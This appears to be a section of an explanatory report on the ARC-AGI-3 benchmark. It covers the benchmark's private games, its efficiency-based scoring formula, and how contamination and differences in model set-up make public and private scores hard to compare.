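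The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and that the best reached 91.25%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its private games

The third set, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by roughly ten to one.

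The designers also made the private games different in kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the private games are harder, include some mechanics that the public games leave out, and are deliberately outside the public distribution. This addresses the problem of private tasks being too similar to public ones, but it means a model's public and private scores can't be compared directly. A lower private score may come from the loss of familiar games, greater difficulty, or new mechanics.

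Familiarity could raise scores considerably, because the scoring rewards efficiency. For each level it completes, an agent earns

min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

where h is the number of actions that a first-time human player needed and a is the number that the agent took. Later levels carry more weight, and the total can't exceed the weight of the levels completed. Suppose the human needed 40 actions. An agent that spends 40 actions exploring and another 40 solving the level earns 0.25. One that already knows the rules and needs only the last 40 earns 1.

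Researchers outside ARC Prize generally have to use the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on them in follow-up tests. Two of the models in the study, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games became public. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but note that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. They interpret the results only as evidence that these models have mastered the public set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games.

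OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets the model keep notes as it plays. The same model reached 99.9% with a different connection between model and game, known as a provider adapter, according to EconoTimes (2026). The software around a model can evidently change its score by more than 37 points, so comparing public and private scores reveals little about memorisation unless both come from the same set-up.

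Contest entries play the fully private games offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open language model that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. The model's weights were not trained on the test games. The entry's agents tried short sequences of actions and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out. Researchers can inspect such files for evidence that a score does not provide. If an agent writes down a correct rule before taking any action that could reveal the rule, it has probably met something similar before.
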